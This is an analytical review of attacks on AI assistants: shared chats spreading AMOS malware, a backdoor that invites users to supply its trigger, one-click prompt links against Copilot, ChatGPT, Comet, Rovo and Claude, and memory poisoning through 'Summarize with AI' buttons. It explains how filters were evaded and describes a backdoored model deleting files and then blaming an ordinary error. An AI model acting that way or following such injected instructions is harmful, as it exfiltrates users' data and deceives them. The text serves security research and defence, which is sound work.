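The result is worrying because most of the participants were graduate students with formal security training, but the study was small and had no comparison group using an unmodified ChatGPT. Another eight people faced a version of the attack in which the researchers changed the instructions saved in a ChatGPT account. Thirteen of the 21 participants across both versions said they had rarely or never considered that ChatGPT's output might be malicious. Those who had considered it tended to miss fewer flaws, but this is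 weak evidence of a link because there were so few people.

Reading the code more carefully does not always help. Ryu and colleagues describe a function that removes semicolons from user input to protect a database. If an attacker replaces the semicolon in that function with a wider character that looks almost the same, the function no longer removes real semicolons and the database is exposed. The researchers did not test whether people spot this change.

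EviLLM's plugin acts after ChatGPT has answered the request correctly and injects nothing into it, so better training of the model cannot stop the attack. The attacker exploits the user's trust in code that seems to come from ChatGPT.

### Shared conversations that carry commands

Criminals have found a way to exploit the same trust without a plugin. ChatGPT and some other chatbots let users share a conversation through a public link on the chatbot's own website. An attacker can share one that recommends a harmful command and then bring people to it through a search engine.

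*AMOS Stealer Exploits AI Trust* (2025), by the security company Huntress, describes one such infection. Huntress investigated an alert on 5 December 2025 from a Mac whose owner had searched Google for how to clear disk space. Near the top of the results were a ChatGPT conversation and a Grok conversation, each on the chatbot's genuine site. The owner opened the ChatGPT conversation, which contained numbered steps and assurances that the procedure would not touch personal data. The owner then pasted its command into the Mac's terminal.

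The command downloaded a script that asked for the computer's password, checked it and used it to take full control. The script then installed Atomic macOS Stealer, or AMOS, a program that collects saved passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. It also replaced any copies it found of two wallet applications with fakes that asked for the owner's recovery phrase. The Mac gave no security warning, because its built-in check on downloaded applications does not inspect commands that a user types or pastes.

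Huntress found the same results for several similar searches. A Mac specialist also reproduced them in The Eclectic Light Company's *How online search and AI can install malware* (2025). In that test, the ChatGPT page appeared first among Google's sponsored results, so someone had probably paid to put it there.

Kaspersky's *Infostealer has entered the chat* (2025) describes a second campaign, which targeted people looking for Atlas, OpenAI's web browser. A sponsored link led to a shared ChatGPT conversation disguised as an installation guide, and the guide's single command again installed AMOS. A line above the conversation identified it as a copy of a chat between ChatGPT and an anonymous user, but a visitor who does not know that ChatGPT chats can be shared could easily mistake the page for official help.

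Investigators have offered different explanations of how the attackers got these texts into a chat. According to Kaspersky, they prompted ChatGPT until it wrote the guide, then cleaned up the earlier part of the conversation. In IT Brew's *With shared AI chats, malware masquerades as help* (2025), a Huntress analyst suggested that the attackers could have had the chatbot fetch a page from elsewhere and display it as its own answer. Both explanations may be correct, for different conversations.

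Kroll's *New AMOS infection vector highlights risks around AI adoption* reports that its investigators asked ChatGPT why it had given the harmful answer and received the reply that it would never normally do so. That reply is poor evidence either way, since a model has no reliable record of why it produced an earlier answer. Underhill (2025) reports in *Fake ChatGPT Support Installs AMOS Infostealer on macOS* that the victim in Kroll's case was trying to fix a sound problem and that the malware took data from the machine.

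Chatbots are a convenient place to host these scams, but the scams also work without them. Trend Micro's *An MDR Analysis of the AMOS Stealer Campaign* describes attackers who spread AMOS through pirated applications and pasted commands, without a chatbot. The Eclectic Light Company's *More malware from Google search* (2026) reports that by January 2026 almost the same command had appeared in articles on the publishing site Medium, again at the top of the sponsored results. It also appeared on forged Apple support pages.

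Attackers have also used shared conversations that contain no command. *Malware campaign abusing ChatGPT shared links detected* (2026), a notice on a government cybersecurity site in Azerbaijan, describes a shared page that displayed a false announcement that ChatGPT's website was down. The page directed visitors to download malware disguised as the ChatGPT desktop application.

In these cases the harmful text goes into the victim's computer, not a model, so none of them is a prompt injection against the victim. They show that criminals will pay to put a chatbot's apparent advice in front of strangers, and that some people will paste what they are told to. An attacker could use the same advertisements to spread a prompt. Kaspersky suggests that anyone unsure about a command paste it into a chatbot and ask whether it is safe. In Kaspersky's experience ChatGPT usually answers such questions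 well, but an attacker who expects this check could include a note to the chatbot in the command.

### Replies that the model itself suggests

Chatbots often end an answer by offering to do something more, and many users accept. *The Invitation Trap* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that exploits this habit. The attack uses a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that stays inactive until the model receives a particular input, called the trigger. With most backdoors, the attacker supplies the trigger or waits for it to turn up by chance, but in this attack the model prompts the user to supply it.

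Suppose a user asks for a script that renames some files. The model provides a good one and suggests a more elegant version that uses a particular programming library. The library's name, which the model chooses to suit the conversation, is the trigger. If the user asks why the library is needed, the model gives reasons to use it. If the user changes the subject, the model behaves normally. If the user names the library and accepts, the model writes the new version and slips in a line that deletes the user's files. If the user complains angrily, the model apologises, attributes the deletion to an ordinary error and promises that it won't happen again.

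The attacker must control either the model or the text that the application places before the user's messages. Wang and colleagues mention poisoned training data, hidden instructions and poisoned retrieved documents. In their experiments, they put eight worked examples of the attack into the model's prompt. A dishonest company that runs a chatbot on someone else's model could do this, as could anyone who publishes a tampered model. An outsider with only a web page would first have to get the examples into the prompt. A long template that users paste in might work, but the researchers did not test this.

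An attacker with that much control could make the model misbehave at any time, but the invitation makes the attack harder to detect. The model stays harmless for users who don't accept it, who may include the people testing the model.

Wang and colleagues measured the attack in two stages. First they had 200 simulated users, played by a language model, talk to the attacking model for up to five turns, and 78.9% of them accepted the suggestion. Then they measured how often DeepSeek-V3.2, with the eight examples in its prompt, delivered the harmful code after a user had accepted. It did so 92.7% of the time. They multiplied the two figures to get an overall success rate:

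0.789 × 0.927 ≈ 0.731, or 73.1%.

When the model made no suggestion and only waited for a likely word, the overall success rate fell to 20.9%. The suggestion therefore accounts for most of the attack's success, at least with these simulated users.

The first of the two figures is weaker because it partly reflects the personalities that the researchers wrote for the simulated users. The simulated novices all accepted, but their instructions described them as insecure about their skills and unlikely to ignore a suggestion. The sceptical experts, 79.1% of whom accepted, had instructions to do so once they heard a plausible justification, which the attacking model could supply.

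To check real behaviour, the researchers also examined 2,958 past ChatGPT conversations in which the model had made a specific suggestion. Nearly half of the users accepted. If half of users accepted and the second figure stayed the same, the overall rate would be about 46%. These were ordinary suggestions, not an attacker's, so a model that pushed harder might persuade more users.

Results also varied between models. GPT-5.1, the only closed model tested, followed the examples up to the harmful step and then wrote ordinary code, so the attack failed. Qwen-3.5-Plus avoided the file-deleting line in nearly half of the cases, sometimes after recognising the examples as malicious. When the researchers replaced that line with an infinite loop, which is less obviously destructive, the attack on Qwen succeeded 85.3% of the time. These results cover only examples placed in a prompt and don't show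 how well any model would resist a backdoor trained into it.

*Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (Zhang and Pei, 2026) describes a trained backdoor of that kind in an agent. When certain subjects come up, the agent looks up what it has stored about the user and sends it out in what looks like an ordinary search. The attacker's server can then return text that steers the conversation towards further disclosures. Here too, the user keeps the attack going by replying naturally.

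In both attacks the user's messages contain nothing suspicious. A user who accepts a suggested library has not pasted anything, and a filter will find only a common technical term in the message. Wang and colleagues propose a defence that rewrites any acceptance as a general instruction to go ahead, so the trigger word never reaches the model. It stopped every attack in their tests, but it relies on the trigger being a word. An attacker who knew about it could train the model to treat the acceptance itself as the trigger.

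## Links that fill in and run a prompt

Many AI assistants accept a prompt in their web address, so anyone can write a link that fills one in. If the assistant submits the prompt without waiting for the user, the attacker only needs the user to click the link.

### From a web address to a message

A web address can end with a question mark and a list of parameters, each with a name and a value. Search engines have long used a parameter called q for search terms, and several assistants use the same name for a prompt. In `?q=What%20is%20a%20heron%3F`, `%20` stands for a space and `%3F` for a question mark. When the browser opens the address, the assistant's page decodes the value and puts "What is a heron?" in the message box. People can bookmark a prompt they need every day this way, and the "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites are links of this kind.

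Most regular users are already logged in to their assistant, and the browser sends their stored login data whenever it opens the site. The prompt therefore runs in the user's own account without the attacker needing the password, and it has access to whatever the assistant can read there, such as past conversations or a connected mailbox.

A message with pasted text usually includes a request in the user's own words, but the attacker writes all of a pre-filled prompt, so the model cannot look for the point where the attacker's text begins. The application has more information about the prompt's origin than it has about pasted text, because it reads the prompt from the link's address and could record that the user did not type it.

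Web developers faced a similar problem long before chatbots. In cross-site request forgery, one website makes a visitor's browser send a request to another site where the visitor is logged in, for example to change the email address on an account. Partly for this reason, developers try to ensure that opening a link only displays something, and that any change requires a further step. Unlike a link to a search engine, which only displays results, a link that runs a prompt can break this rule, because the assistant may follow whatever instructions the prompt contains.

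### What the click authorises

The meaning of the click depends on what the assistant's page does with the prompt.

| What the page does | What the user can see before sending | What the user has agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| Fills in the prompt and waits | The whole prompt | Sending that prompt |
| Sends the prompt at once | Nothing | Opening a page |
| Fills in the prompt and waits, but hides part of it | The harmless part | Sending the harmless part |

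If the page waits for the user to press Enter, clicking the link only opens a draft, which the user can read before sending. This protects people who read the draft and understand it. It does much less for someone who clicked a link that promised a summary and presses Enter to get it, or for someone looking at a jumble of symbols like the prompts that Fu and colleagues generated.

If the page sends the prompt as soon as it opens, the application treats the user's agreement to open a website as agreement to send a message. The security researcher Olejnik makes this point about Perplexity's Comet browser, which treated a click as if the user had typed the instruction. Reading more carefully cannot help the user, because there is nothing to read until the model has the prompt.

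Hidden text also undermines the user's decision. The user reads and approves the part of the prompt that the page displays, but the application sends the hidden part along with it. Even a careful reader therefore approves a different message from the one the model receives.

### Reprompt

*Reprompt* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, is the fullest public account of a prompt that ran immediately. It describes an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version of Microsoft's assistant. Varonis made the attack public in January 2026.

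The attacker sends the victim a link to Copilot's genuine website, by email or any other channel. When the victim clicks it, Copilot opens in the victim's logged-in session and runs the prompt as if the victim had typed and submitted it. The prompt makes Copilot fetch a page from the attacker's server and include a detail about the victim, such as a username, in the page's address. Samoilenko's invisible images carried data out of ChatGPT in much the same way, but in that attack the victim's browser made the request, rather than the chatbot.

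Copilot had safeguards against this. It usually refused to fetch an address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before making the request. Varonis overcame the refusal by presenting the task as a puzzle that the user needed help with. The check on sensitive data covered only the first request. In one test, Copilot twice fetched an address containing a made-up secret phrase, removing the phrase the first time but sending it the second. Varonis suspects that Microsoft limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

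A prompt of this kind steals only one item, and anyone who reads the link can see which. Varonis therefore wrote a version that told Copilot to keep following whatever instructions the attacker's server returned. Each response from the server contained a new instruction, first asking for the victim's local time, then their location, then what Copilot had learned about them, and then a summary of their last conversation. An attacker could base each question on the previous answer, for instance by asking about clients after learning that the victim was a lawyer.

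This chain combines a user-driven injection (the prompt in the link) with indirect ones (the server's replies). Under a ranking of instructions like OpenAI's, the replies would have no authority of their own. But a user can tell an assistant to follow the instructions on a page, and the prompt in the link does this in the user's name. If the model treats that prompt as the user's own request, it may also follow the server's instructions.

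The later instructions also never appear in the link, so nobody can tell from the link what the attacker will take. Varonis concludes that monitoring software on the victim's computer won't catch the theft. That holds for software that checks the prompt for requests for private data. But the prompt still has to send Copilot to an unfamiliar server for instructions, and a filter could treat that as suspicious.

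Closing the Copilot tab did not end the attack because, according to Varonis, the session remained valid. Closing a tab does not log the user out, and it does not necessarily stop work that an assistant has already begun on its maker's servers. According to Ars Technica's *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot* (2026), the data taken in the test included the target's name, location and details of specific events from the chat history.

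Microsoft patched the flaw, and a company spokesperson said in SecurityWeek's *New ‘Reprompt’ Attack Silently Siphons Microsoft Copilot Data* that it was working on further measures against similar techniques. Varonis reported that customers of Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise version, were not affected.

### SearchLeak and the enterprise version

In June a related attack worked on Microsoft 365 Copilot after all. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) describes the attack, which used Copilot's Enterprise Search, a tool that finds emails, meetings and files belonging to the user's organisation. The search page took search terms from a q parameter, and Copilot also followed instructions that an attacker put there. Varonis had not expected the technique to work in a product that was supposed to have extra guardrails.

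The attack needed two older kinds of web flaw to get the data out. The prompt made Copilot search the victim's mailbox and write the title of an email into the address of an image. To guard against images in replies, Microsoft's page converted Copilot's finished reply into plain code, which a browser displays without loading anything. But the page also displayed the reply while Copilot was still writing it, so the browser requested the image before the conversion happened. This is a race condition, a flaw in which the outcome depends on which of two steps happens first.

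Microsoft's page had a content security policy, a list of the sites from which the browser may load images. The list included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, but not the attacker's server, so the attack sent the request through Bing. Bing offers a search by image, which fetches an image from an address the user supplies. The browser sent its request to Bing, and Bing's servers then requested an address on the attacker's server, with the email's title included in the address.

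Stealing an email's title can expose a login code, since many services put these codes in the subject line, and the title in Varonis's example contained one. The attacker could have used the same prompt to request anything the victim could open through Copilot at work, including calendar entries and documents in SharePoint or OneDrive. The victim had some chance of noticing the theft, since they could see Copilot "thinking" for a moment and might find the reply odd. The attack depended on all three flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped this version.

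The Next Web points out that the link led to a genuine Microsoft domain, so ordinary phishing filters were unlikely to flag it. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, records the flaw as fully mitigated, with no action required from customers and no known exploitation.

### CoSnitch and the second parameter

Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another attack on Copilot Personal. In this one, the q parameter only filled in the message box, so the user would still have had to press Enter, but a second, undocumented parameter made the page run the prompt as soon as it loaded.

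Varonis's researchers learned of that parameter from Copilot. They asked why a link could not run a prompt by itself, and followed each refusal with another question. Copilot's explanation of why this was impossible included the parameter's name and a description of the protections that were supposed to have disabled it. A model's account of its own product is weak evidence, as Kroll's exchange with ChatGPT showed, but this one was easy to check, and when the researchers built the link, the prompt ran.

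This description differs from Varonis's account of Reprompt, in which q alone was enough to run a prompt. Between the two sets of tests, Microsoft may have changed Copilot to wait for the user instead of sending a link's prompt automatically. Varonis does not reconcile the two accounts, so the date of any change is unclear.

Reprompt had taken information Copilot had from its chats, whereas CoSnitch could also reach services the user had connected, such as Gmail, Google Drive and a calendar. In one test, Copilot found an email containing a password in plain text. The prompt then had Copilot encode the stolen text, put it in a web address and fetch that address from the attacker's server. The encoding made the text fit into the address and disguised it from filters that look for passwords. Varonis stresses that Gmail had no flaw. The user had given Copilot permission to read the mailbox, and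 Copilot could not distinguish the attacker's request from the user's. Varonis also found that a web page could write instructions into Copilot's memory when a user asked Copilot to summarize the page.

Varonis reported CoSnitch to Microsoft in December 2025, before Reprompt was published, and Microsoft shipped the patches on 18 August 2026. Copilot Personal was apparently still vulnerable to a one-click attack for about seven months after the Reprompt fix.

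Microsoft published an advisory on CoSnitch the same day, crediting a Varonis researcher and two other people, one of them at Microsoft. Microsoft rated both CoSnitch and SearchLeak critical, but gave CoSnitch 8.8 and SearchLeak 6.5 on the industry's common ten-point severity scale. CoSnitch scored higher because Microsoft scored SearchLeak only for exposing data, and CoSnitch also for letting an attacker alter data and disrupt the service. The scores don't account for how valuable the data is, so SearchLeak scored lower even though it was the attack that reached a company's files.

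### ChatGPT, Comet and Rovo

Other researchers found links that run prompts before Varonis did, and Varonis cites two of them. The security company Tenable reported to OpenAI on 15 April 2025 that ChatGPT's web page submitted the prompt in a link without asking the user to confirm it. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) notes that the link could also select the model and switch on web search, so an attacker could presumably choose the model easiest to steer.

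The prompt in the link could look innocent even to a user who read it. In Tenable's stealthier version, it only asked ChatGPT to summarise a website, and the attacker's instructions were on that site.

OpenAI had a fix in place for all users by 30 April, but on 6 May Tenable found that the problem persisted. On 11 July, three days before Tenable planned to publish, OpenAI said it had added protections that use the Sec-Fetch-Site header. Browsers send this header to indicate whether a request came from another site, so ChatGPT can treat a link on another site differently from an address the user typed.

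LayerX, a browser security company, found a similar weakness in Comet, a browser with a built-in assistant that can use the owner's email and calendar. A link to Perplexity could contain a question and a parameter naming the collection of material to consult. If the assistant did not recognise the name, it read from its memory of the user instead of searching the web. Perplexity's software checked outgoing data for sensitive content, but encoding the data got it past this check. LayerX built one link that made the assistant copy the user's emails to LayerX's server and another that took calendar invitations. LayerX says a silent redirect works as well as a click, so the link a user opens need not look like a link to an assistant.

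LayerX submitted its findings to Perplexity on 27 August 2025. Perplexity replied that it could not identify any security impact and marked the report "Not Applicable". The attack became public that October as "CometJacking", the name used in The Hacker News' *CometJacking* (2025). In *Prompt Injection in AI Browsers*, the security expert Schneier cited it as a reason AIs are not ready to be personal assistants. Schneier relied on coverage of LayerX's work, so his comment does not settle its dispute with Perplexity.

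A workplace assistant may have access to far more than one person's mail. Varonis' *RovoBlast* (2026) describes a one-click attack on Rovo, the assistant that Atlassian builds into Jira, Confluence and its other workplace products. Customers can connect Rovo to more than 50 platforms and cannot fully uninstall it. The address of a Rovo chat normally includes a code for the user's organisation. If an attacker left the code out, Atlassian's site filled in the user's default organisation, so the same link would work on employees of many companies.

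Rovo gave no warning, asked for no confirmation and did not label the chat as started from a link. Varonis rarely needed tricks to get past Rovo's safeguards, and a built-in research agent that browses the web could send the data out. SecurityWeek lists three demonstrations, which took Confluence pages, Jira tickets and SharePoint content containing personal data. Atlassian fixed the flaw before Varonis published it.

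Varonis uses these cases to revise Willison's well-known rule that an agent is dangerous when it combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. Varonis says the assistant in SearchLeak had no internet access of its own, and the data left through the user's browser and Bing. Cutting off an assistant's internet access is therefore not enough to make it safe. Willison's third condition has to include everything that handles the assistant's output, not just the assistant's own tools.

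### Claude and the text that the box did not show

Anthropic's Claude.ai had the safer design, in which a link filled in the message box but the user had to press Enter to send the message. *Three Vulnerabilities, One Click* (Luz, 2026) showed how an attacker could still deceive the user. Luz, who leads research at the company Oasis Security, found that the box did not display text placed inside certain HTML tags, the codes that structure a web page. The user might see only a request to summarise the news, but pressing Enter also sent the hidden text.

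The full message appeared in the conversation afterwards, so an attentive user would notice something was wrong, but by then Claude might already have acted on the message.

Luz wanted an attack that would work on a plain account with no connected services. Even on such an account, Claude could search the user's past conversations and run code in a sandbox, a closed environment whose programs may contact only a short list of servers. That list included Anthropic's programming interface, which lets customers store files. The hidden prompt contained the key to the attacker's account and presented the task as a coding exercise in which the upload was expected to fail. Claude picked an earlier conversation about health, saved it to a file and uploaded it to that account. In SearchLeak, too, the data reached the attacker through a destination that the developers trusted, in that case Bing.

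To bring people to the link, Luz used a flaw in another Anthropic site, claude.com, which would redirect visitors to any address included in a link. Google requires the address displayed in an ad to match the site it links to, so an ad could display claude.com, pass Google's check and still send the visitor to the prepared chat. Google also lets advertisers upload a list of email addresses and show an ad to those people, so an attacker could target chosen victims. This part of the plan is realistic, because criminals were already buying search ads to send people to shared ChatGPT conversations. It is less clear how many people would press Enter on a prompt they had not written, and Luz did not measure this.

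Anthropic had fixed the hidden-text flaw by the time the report appeared in March 2026. *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026), a shorter account of the attack, says that Anthropic was still working on the other two flaws.

Oasis Security then found a version that did not require the user to press Enter. Claude Desktop, the application for personal computers, can be opened by clicking a link, much as clicking an email address opens a mail program. Oasis Security's *Hijacking Claude Desktop Through the claude:// URL Scheme* reports that the application sent the link's prompt straight to the model. The prompt appeared in the conversation, but the application showed only the opening lines of a long message and hid the rest. An attacker could begin with a harmless request for a picture made of letters and put the real instructions in the hidden part.

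A desktop agent can also do more damage, because many users give it access to their files. Such an agent may ask the user to approve each change to a file, and a request that appeared right after the user clicked a link would look suspicious. The researchers therefore wrote an instruction for Claude to add a "remote debugging" feature to any program it wrote later in the session. When the user asked for a small script, the agent requested permission to write the file, and the user had good reason to agree. When the user ran the script, it connected to the attacker's computer and could give the attacker control of the user's machine.

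The permission prompt worked as designed in this demonstration. The user knew Claude was about to write a file and wanted it to, but could not have known that an earlier link had changed what the file would contain.

Anthropic changed Claude Desktop so that it fills in a link's prompt and waits for the user to send it. The company had also closed the redirect that made the deceptive ads possible.

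### Demonstrations and criminal use

Security researchers carried out all of these attacks as demonstrations, and their reports describe no criminal use. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch, and Microsoft reported none for CoSnitch or SearchLeak in its advisories. The companies that run the assistants are in the best position to know, since the prompts pass through their servers. But Microsoft also has a reason to prefer finding none, and according to Varonis, the network traffic from a CoSnitch theft looks the same as when Copilot fetches any other page. The lack of known cases is therefore only modest evidence that criminals haven't used these links.

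Most of the evidence comes from companies that sell security products, which have a commercial reason to emphasise how far an attack reaches and how hard it is to detect. Varonis, for instance, presents CoSnitch as a way to take data from enterprises, although the flaw was in the consumer version of Copilot and would expose a company only if an employee had connected work accounts or discussed work there. The fixes from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Atlassian confirm that the flaws were real. The only evidence for Comet is LayerX's demonstration, which Perplexity rejected. Luz says his upload prompt worked consistently, and Varonis says one click on a Rovo link was usually enough, but none of the reports gives a success rate over a stated number of attempts.

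Several people found the same flaws independently. Microsoft credits three people with finding CoSnitch, and another researcher had reported the Claude Desktop flaw to Anthropic before Oasis Security did. This overlap makes the findings more credible, but it also suggests the flaws were not especially hard to find, and an attacker who found one would have had no reason to report it.

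## Instructions saved in an assistant's memory

A pasted prompt or a pre-filled link normally affects only the conversation it appears in. But if it gets the assistant to save something to memory, it can also affect conversations the user starts weeks later.

### How an assistant comes to save something

ChatGPT can save a memory by calling a tool, as it does to search the web. The model writes a short note about the user, and the application stores it with the user's account. The model can do this when the user asks, or on its own when a detail seems useful for later.

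Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,050 of these notes in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, using chat histories donated by 80 users. They searched the messages that led to the notes for words such as "remember" and "store", and found a request to save something in only 4% of cases. This method misses requests phrased in other ways, so the true share may be higher, but the model evidently saved most of the notes without being asked.

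In other systems, a separate program reads the conversation and picks out what to save. With either design, an attacker can plant a false note by getting suitable text into the conversation. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) gives the example of a web page with text stating that the user prefers to skip the second step of a login check. The agent stores this as a preference and skips the step in every later session. In another example, a document contains an instruction to save a false exemption from the check if the user answers "yes". The agent summarises the document and asks the user a question, and an ordinary "yes" triggers the save.

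A pre-filled link is more direct, because it puts the request to remember something in the user's own message. To the model, it looks like an explicit request from the user. Such requests accounted for 4% of Dash and colleagues' sample, and the memories they create are supposed to be the ones users control.

### One click and a later recommendation

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers illustrated the attack with an invented website called ProductivityHub. A reader opens an article of productivity tips and clicks a "Summarize with AI" button. The button is a link that gives the assistant a pre-filled prompt to summarize the article and remember the site as the best source of productivity advice. The reader gets the summary and has no reason to think about the button again.

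The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* describes Microsoft's screenshot of the assistant's memory after the click. A new entry under "Interests" stated that the assistant had summarised the article and treated ProductivityHub as the user's preferred source for productivity advice.

The prompt had made a claim about the website, but the saved note described a preference of the user. The note did not mention the button or otherwise record where the claim came from. A pasted message contains the attacker's own wording, which might reveal the attack, but the model had rewritten this claim in its usual style for notes about the user.

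Suppose the reader asks a few weeks later how to plan a working week. Before the model answers, the application adds saved memories to the prompt. Some applications add all of them, while others add only those most relevant to the question. The model takes the supposed preference into account, as it would a real one, and recommends ProductivityHub. *MEMORY Wins All* (2026) points out that the model receives memories as trusted context, so a planted entry can affect every request that recalls it for as long as the entry exists.

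The saved line may also affect what the model reads before it answers. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may use memories to word its web searches. ChatGPT may list a memory among the sources below a response, but OpenAI warns that this list may not show everything that shaped the answer.

Microsoft demonstrated the click and the line saved in the assistant's memory. It only predicts the biased recommendation, using the example of an imaginary finance chief who commits millions to a cloud provider on a poisoned assistant's advice.

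A planted memory can also do harm without naming a company. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) discusses stored preferences, such as "keep it brief", that can lead an assistant to leave out a warning when the user later asks about health or money. Everything in the answer may be true, so checking its claims would not reveal the missing warning.

Newer versions of ChatGPT rely less on separate notes. OpenAI's "improved memory" continually updates a summary of what ChatGPT has learned from past chats and other sources. When ChatGPT began using chat history in 2025, Willison objected that he could no longer browse individual notes and delete the unhelpful ones. A prompt from a button stays in the chat history as the user's own request, so it might influence the summary even if the model never saves a separate note.

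### What Microsoft counted

Microsoft calls the practice "AI recommendation poisoning". Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related links in email traffic and identified prompts written to plant a promotional message in an assistant's memory. Their report gives the number of distinct prompts as "over 50" in the summary and 50 in the body. The prompts came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including finance, health and legal services.

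All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the prompts Microsoft quotes are instructions to remember a site as a trusted or authoritative source. The most aggressive ones were meant to save whole paragraphs of advertising copy, including product features, in the assistant's memory.

The count is weak evidence of how common the practice is, because it leaves out buttons whose links never appeared in an email and Microsoft gives no total number of AI links for comparison. Reflectiz's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* reports similar prompts behind "Ask AI" buttons on commercial websites, including pages that compare a company with its competitors. These findings confirm that the practice extends beyond email, but they don't show that it works.

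Microsoft counted attempts but does not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants saved the message or whether anyone made a different decision as a result. It says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some of the behaviour reported earlier. Its examples of harm are hypothetical, including the small business that fails after investing its reserves in cryptocurrency. Several prompts promoted health sites, but Microsoft gives no case of a patient who received bad advice.

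Some later accounts omit these limits. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, reports "over 50 companies" instead of 31. It also classifies the harm as realised because Microsoft had tracked actual attempts.

### Where the buttons come from

Microsoft traced the buttons to free tools that marketers had promoted openly. In June 2025, the marketer Yesilyurt (2025) presented the method in *Why "AI Share Buttons" Might Be the Smartest Growth Hack* under the name CiteMET, short for "Cited, Memorable, Effective, Trackable". Websites were losing visitors from Google, and he proposed winning some back through what he called "SEO for AI memory". SEO, or search engine optimisation, is the work of getting a site to rank higher in search results.

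Yesilyurt supplied a WordPress plugin, a link generator called *AI Share Button URL Creator*, and sample links for five AI services. He suggested that online shops run a campaign before Black Friday, so that customers' assistants would already have the brand in memory when customers asked what to buy. LLMrefs, a company that tracks brands' visibility in AI answers, maintains a ready-made code package, *citemet*, whose listed uses include building "brand presence in AI conversation memory". With these tools, a website owner needs almost no technical skill to add the buttons.

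It is less clear whether the buttons bring in customers. In Search Engine Land's *AI buttons*, the consultant Casey Markee gives figures from a well-known food blog that added AI buttons and page summaries in June 2025. Visits from ChatGPT rose from 232 in one five-month period to 1,835 in the same period a year later. These figures do not separate the effect of saved memories from that of the summaries or of ChatGPT's own growth. Visitors used the buttons mainly to adapt recipes, clicking 5,416 times for ingredient substitutions and 745 times for a summary.

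### Whether a planted memory lasts

For a planted memory to affect an answer, the assistant has to save it, retrieve it in a later conversation and then act on it. The chance that all three happen is

P(saved) × P(retrieved, if saved) × P(used, if retrieved).

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured each of these separately in *Hidden in Memory*. They put the attacker's text in a document that the user gives the assistant. One language model wrote the text and another criticised it until it worked reliably. The table gives their results for memories meant to change what the assistant says, such as a false preference for a brand. The last two columns are for later questions on a related subject.

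| Model | Saved | Retrieved | Used once retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 94% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 92% | 54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 91% | 69% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 90% | 83% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 91% | 78% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 95% | 85% |

For GPT-5.5, the product is 0.998 × 0.92 × 0.54, or about 50%. The researchers' own end-to-end estimates ranged from 41.0% to 73.9% across the models for related questions, and were at most 1% for unrelated ones. A company that wants to influence purchases only needs the attack to work on related questions, and commercial manipulation was among the easiest goals to plant.

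The success rates depend heavily on the wording. A cruder version, which hid the message in a fake customer review, got GPT-5.5 to save the memory only 4.2% of the time and never got Claude Sonnet 4.6 to save it. The researchers also tried some attacks on the assistants' public websites, where ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 cases. These attacks had been chosen because they had already succeeded in the laboratory, so the results show that the weakness exists in real products but not how often a new attack would work.

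*Hidden in Memory* tested each memory in a new conversation but did not follow it over a long series of conversations. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) did, using five open-source memory systems. An agent running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked through a series of tasks, such as banking and travel planning, and started a new session for each. The researchers added an attacker's instruction to one tool result in the first session, so only memory could carry it into later sessions. With an unoptimised instruction, the agent pursued the attacker's goal in at least one later session in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system.

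In longer runs that mixed different kinds of task, the effect weakened over successive sessions in four of the systems. In the fifth, Letta, the instruction was still affecting about 15% of tasks after more than 30 sessions. Yang and colleagues attribute this to Letta's core memory, which supplies the same context in every session. But when they first filled each system's memory with about 50 ordinary conversations, the instruction had no effect in Letta, probably because it rarely reached the core memory. In the other systems, it affected at most 5.3% of later tasks.

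A planted line therefore lasts longest if the application includes every saved memory in each prompt. If the application selects only some memories, the line is used less often as others accumulate. Pulipaka and colleagues report that ChatGPT includes all of them, which would favour the attacker, although OpenAI's newer summary may work differently.

*Bad Memory* (2026), which comes closest to testing a saved "trusted source", reports trials of an instruction in an agent's memory to promote a particular brand. GPT-5.5 recommended the brand in all ten trials in the first later session and in nine of ten in the second. The older GPT-5.2 recommended it in four trials in the first session and two in the second. Claude Haiku recommended it once in the first session and never in the second, and Claude Opus never did. Ten trials are few, but the gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus is too wide to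 be chance.

These experiments did not use a "Summarize with AI" button. Such a button may make it easier to get an instruction saved, because the request seems to come from the user. When Pulipaka and colleagues told models not to save memories from documents, some models resisted most attacks but still saved what users directly asked them to save. But an assistant's maker could block familiar phrases such as "trusted source".

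*From Prompt to Purchase* (2026) examined the browsing and AI conversations of people who had agreed to share them, and found that assistants' recommendations can move users towards brands they had not previously engaged with. This supports Microsoft's concern, although a biased recommendation may still not change what anyone buys. The recommendations studied were ordinary ones and the researchers did not control who received them, so the paper does not measure the effect of a planted memory.

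### Advertising or attack

Markee considers most AI buttons closer to bookmarks than to prompt injections, because the user can see the prompt, edit it or ignore it, and the saved memory affects only that user's assistant. He agrees that hidden instructions are deceptive. Microsoft compares the practice to adware, which installs itself without people's informed consent and then keeps showing them advertisements. Markee and Microsoft disagree about the buttons, but both judge them by whether the user knows about the instruction and agrees to it.

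A button labelled "Remember this site" passes this test if it does only that, but a "Summarize with AI" button that also saves an endorsement fails because its label mentions only the summary. As with other pre-filled links, showing users the prompt before it is sent protects only those who read it.

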